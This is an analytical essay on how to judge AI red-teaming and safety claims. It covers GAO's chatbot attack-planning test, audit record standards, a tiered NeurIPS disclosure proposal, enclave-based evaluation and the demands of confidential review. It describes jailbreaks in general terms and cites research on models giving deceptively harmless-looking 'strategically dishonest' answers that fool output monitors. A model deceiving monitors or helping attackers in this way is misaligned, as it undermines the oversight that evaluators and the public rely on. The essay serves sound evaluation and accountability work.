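The GAO test is much weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. Even if the four tests were a random sample of attempts by similar people, four successes out of four would support a lower bound of only 47% on the success rate, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/4) = 0.47). The tests also can't show which chatbot is safest. Each chatbot faced one scenario once, so a difference between two of them could come from the scenario, the investigator or chance. Anthropic's objection to comparing the models is sound on this point.

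The number of prompts matters here too. FedScoop quotes Walsh on a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts that GAO had submitted. By the company's count, a third drew harmless answers, a third drew refusals, and the rest apparently drew redirections to something less harmful. Taken literally, this count includes no harmful answers, but the fractions may be rough, or investigators may have assembled part of the plan from answers that each looked harmless. If 10 of the 300 answers were harmful, the company could accurately report an attack success rate of about 3%, and GAO could accurately report that it had obtained the plan it wanted.

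Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO more cautiously notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its own investigators may have been better or worse at this than most terrorists.

GAO adds in its online summary that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". The four tests didn't measure the time saved, which would have required a second group of people planning the same attacks with only a search engine. Researchers call the difference in what two such groups can do "uplift".

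### Records that an outside auditor could follow

Although the public can't see the prompts, GAO's staff can't simply throw them away. Mascaro describes the investigation as a performance audit, and GAO's performance audits follow the *Government Auditing Standards*, often called the Yellow Book, which GAO itself writes. The standards require auditors to keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what they did, what evidence they found and how they reached their conclusions. If auditors leave sensitive information out of a public report, they must disclose the omission and explain it. Independent reviewers must examine each audit organisation's work at least once every three years.

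For the chatbot test, such records should include the conversations and the experts' opinions. A reviewer could then check whether the chatbots supplied the dangerous details or only repeated what investigators had typed. The records should also show whether the bomb squad commander read a whole plan or an extract. Both points affect how worrying the result is, and readers of the public report have to trust GAO on them.

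The rule allows a confidential review but doesn't guarantee one. The independent reviewers look at only a selection of audits and may never open the files on this one. If they do, they may be experts in auditing who know little about jailbreaks. The standard also requires only that an outsider be able to understand the work, not repeat it. Even perfect records of a conversation from April can't show how the same chatbot would respond in December.

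GAO could find that out by sending its old prompts to the current models and publishing only how many still worked. This would give the public some evidence about the improvements all four companies say they have made. GAO would also need to try some new wordings, in case the companies had blocked only the old ones.

Red-teaming vendors have no general duty to keep such records. In a non-binding guide, OWASP advises buyers to ask for replayable logs and for severity scores that the vendor can explain. Replayable logs go further than the Yellow Book requires. A bank that wants them has to require them in its contract, and then the logs go to the bank, not to the people who read the vendor's advertising.

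### Less access, weaker claims

Neither the Yellow Book nor the buyers' guide stops a tester from making a strong public claim based on secret evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this in papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Under the rule, the fewer people who can examine the evidence, the less a paper may claim.

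Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI research applies stricter reproducibility standards to less important claims. A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code and test set, although little depends on its results. A claim that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon can affect whether a developer releases the model, but may be supported by only a few sentences about a red team. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which they chose because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative to date. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

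They also cite a 2025 study by Panfilov and colleagues on "strategic dishonesty", in which a model responds to a harmful request with an answer that sounds dangerous but is useless in practice. Such answers fooled every automated output-based monitor in the study. A vendor that relies on an automatic judge could therefore report many successful attacks that would not help a criminal. Consulting a bomb squad commander, as GAO did, is a sensible protection against this, but it would be expensive to repeat for thousands of answers.

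Under the proposal, a paper's authors would list each of their safety claims and the evidence someone would need to evaluate it. They would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and scoring methods, and what remains uncertain. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

- Public disclosure is the default. The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, with enough instructions for others to rerun the test. They may use the result like any other scientific evidence.
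- Controlled disclosure is for material that would be risky to publish. A confidential panel or approved auditors examine it, and the public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and a statement from the reviewers. The result can support a strong claim, but a qualified one.
- Restricted disclosure is for material that the authors can't show even to a confidential panel. They may mention the result as background, but not as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

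Authors might avoid publishing material by calling it dangerous, so reviewers could challenge the choice of tier. The scheme would start with a checklist in its first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review confidential material for at most five papers. In the third, accepted papers would carry a label such as "Confidentially Reviewed", and the conference could reject a paper whose authors had no good reason for secrecy.

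Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate how this would work with an invented submission, which accidentally shows the value of openness. One of its public claims is that safety training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. Any reader can catch this error, but only the panel could have done so if the claim had been in a confidential file.

People could mistake the labels for ratings of test quality, when they only show who was able to examine a test. A team that published a badly designed test in full would get the best label. But its critics would have everything they needed to find the fault, while critics of a restricted test would have almost nothing to work with.

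The proposal's narrow scope is a bigger problem, because Cisco's post about DeepSeek R1, system cards, GAO reports and vendors' sales pages are not conference papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that leading developers submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company website can't. That may persuade a developer's researchers, but it will have little influence on a security vendor's marketing department. A regulator or journalist could still apply the same rule to a claim from any source, without waiting for NeurIPS.

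### "An outside red team found no dangerous uplift"

Suppose a developer wants to make this claim about biological weapons. It hires a vendor, which recruits 100 people without training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory-planning task that requires similar skills. Half of them can use the new model with its safeguards off, and the other half can use only a search engine. Six of the 50 people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with five of the 50 without it.

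The model's users did 2 percentage points better, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends up to about 15 points. If the developer had decided in advance that an increase of 20 points would be dangerous, the test would support the claim that uplift on this task was below that threshold, but not that there was no uplift. If the developer had set the threshold at 10 points, the same results would be inconclusive.

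The developer could assert the following in each tier:

| Tier | What others can examine | What the developer could assert |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The task, the plans, the scoring rules, the threshold and the model version | "On this task, the model raised the success rate of untrained people by less than our 20-point threshold. Here are the materials for repeating the test." |
| Controlled | The same materials, but only for a confidential panel | "A vendor measured an uplift below our threshold on a task that we can't publish. Independent reviewers examined the method and found it adequate for this version of the model. Their statement lists its limits." |
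| Restricted | Only a description of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | "A vendor has tested this model for biological uplift. We can't show anyone else the materials, and we do not offer the result as evidence that the model is safe to release." |

The original sentence does not appear in any row. "No dangerous uplift" omits the threshold, the task and the participants, which determine what the result means. A developer could add these details at very little risk, even if it kept the task itself secret.

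The restricted statement is deliberately weak, perhaps too weak for a developer to bother publishing, so that a developer that wants to say more has a reason to find a reviewer. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that some material may be too sensitive even for confidential review, such as live tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the most important safety evidence could then never count towards a release decision in a paper. In practice, very few tests should fall into this tier in countries with a government institute that handles secret material. If the British institute can read the task, for example, the developer can use controlled disclosure.

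GAO's test could probably qualify for controlled disclosure too. GAO would have to show the records to reviewers who understand both explosives and jailbreaks, and publish their opinion.

### What other standards add

The three tiers don't specify what a public report should contain. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, does so for tests of chemical and biological dangers and includes a three-page template. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they got the model to perform at its best, how people scored on the same questions and how the results affected their decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their list of claims to fit with STREAM. A developer can follow most of the standard without publishing any test questions, so it suits controlled disclosure well.

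Confidential reviews vary in thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thorough a review was. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time. The highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels would distinguish between two developers who both truthfully say that outsiders examined their secret tests, when one showed an auditor some documents for a week and the other gave auditors lasting access to its records. By this measure, METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was fairly light, because it relied only on the internal version of that report.

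AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the reviewers' own ties to the company. Ideally, a reader would have all of this information about a secret test. A detailed report is less convincing if its author hopes to work for the developer soon, and an independent reviewer who saw only a summary can add little to that summary.

### Keeping both the model and the questions private

Some secrecy problems have a technical solution. A vendor like Gray Swan has to trust developers not to keep its test questions. Developers won't give the vendor their models instead, because a copy is very valuable. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 paper that outside evaluation of proprietary models needs privacy for both the evaluator and the developer.

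One method uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted and hidden even from the computer's owner. A test could run like this:

1. The developer and the vendor agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases only the total.
2. The chip loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it. Both sides check that this matches the program they agreed on.
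3. The developer sends the model and the vendor sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this program can open them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

The vendor tests the model without obtaining it or revealing the questions to the developer. If the developer also publishes a fingerprint of the tested model, a regulator could check that the developer later released the same one. A commitment to the hidden questions, like the one described for Gray Swan, would let the regulator check that the vendor had not changed them.

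Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Cryptographic methods that compute directly on encrypted data can remove the need for this trust, but they are far too slow for ordinary use with the largest models.

A score alone is also a poor basis for judging a red team's work. METR could correct its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 because people read the model's work. If an enclave had deleted the answers, the mistake would have remained. Human red teamers also need to see each refusal to devise a better attack. The program could show the vendor the answers, but then the developer would have to accept the risk that the vendor learns something confidential. Enclaves are thus most useful for fixed sets of questions with clear scoring rules, and least useful for the open-ended attacks that make up much of red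 teaming.

When the European Commission tests a model itself, it can take the simpler approach of ordering the developer to turn off logging. The Commission must then trust the developer to do so or have someone on the premises check that logging is off.

### Cost, leaks and a small circle of reviewers

Confidential review takes a lot of expert time. Most authors could answer the first question on the NeurIPS checklist in minutes, but those who make safety claims might need several hours to list them all, and the panel would then have to read the material. The limit of five papers a year would be far too low if regulators wanted the same treatment for every major model. If ten developers each released two flagship models a year, and each model had one outside test for each of the four risks in the European Code, there would be 80 tests a year.

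Vishwarupe and colleagues want to spread the work among several hosts, such as national AI institutes, METR and the Center for AI Safety, and to choose the host by subject. They would also let a single reviewer handle secret material that isn't dangerous, such as a vendor's ordinary test questions. This would help with commercial secrets but wouldn't reduce the load for material on biological weapons or cyberattacks, which would always require the full panel.

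More readers also mean more chances of a leak. If each of seven reviewers had a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7%. The proposal calls for logs of who opened each file, which may deter a careless reviewer and help trace a leak but can't undo it. For a short jailbreak that works on many models, it would be safer to let reviewers read it in a secure room or to show them only the models' answers.

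Vishwarupe and colleagues compare their panel to medical ethics boards, which review confidential patient records, and to the teams that handle unpublished software flaws. These comparisons show that confidential review can work. But few people in the world can judge the quality of a biological uplift test, whereas a hospital can find new ethics board members among thousands of local doctors and lawyers. Many of the people who can judge these tests have worked for a developer or tested its models, or hope to.

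The proposed panel would consist of academics without ties to industry and staff of government institutes. They would serve three-year terms and step aside from reviewing anyone they had collaborated with in the past five years. That is much stricter than AEF-1, which does not cover previous jobs, and it might be too strict to work. The British and American institutes ran the agent competition with Gray Swan and several developers, so anyone who took part might be barred from reviewing Gray Swan's tests until the end of 2030, which would exclude some of the people who know the tests best.

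A shorter exclusion period would let more experts join the panel, but it would bring back the close ties to developers that critics see in METR. METR is also one of the proposed hosts, although its staff could not sit on the panel. This matters less if the host only stores the files. A host that also advises the reviewers on what to look for should meet the same conditions as the panel.

Recruiting from other fields would help more than adjusting the number of years. A statistician from a drug regulator can tell whether 50 people per group are enough, and a retired bomb technician can tell whether a plan would work. Neither needs a career in AI safety, and a specialist could explain the jailbreaks to them. The organisers could also occasionally slip the reviewers a file with a known flaw, such as a judge that misses half of the successful attacks. If a panel approved that file, readers would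 have reason to doubt its other approvals.
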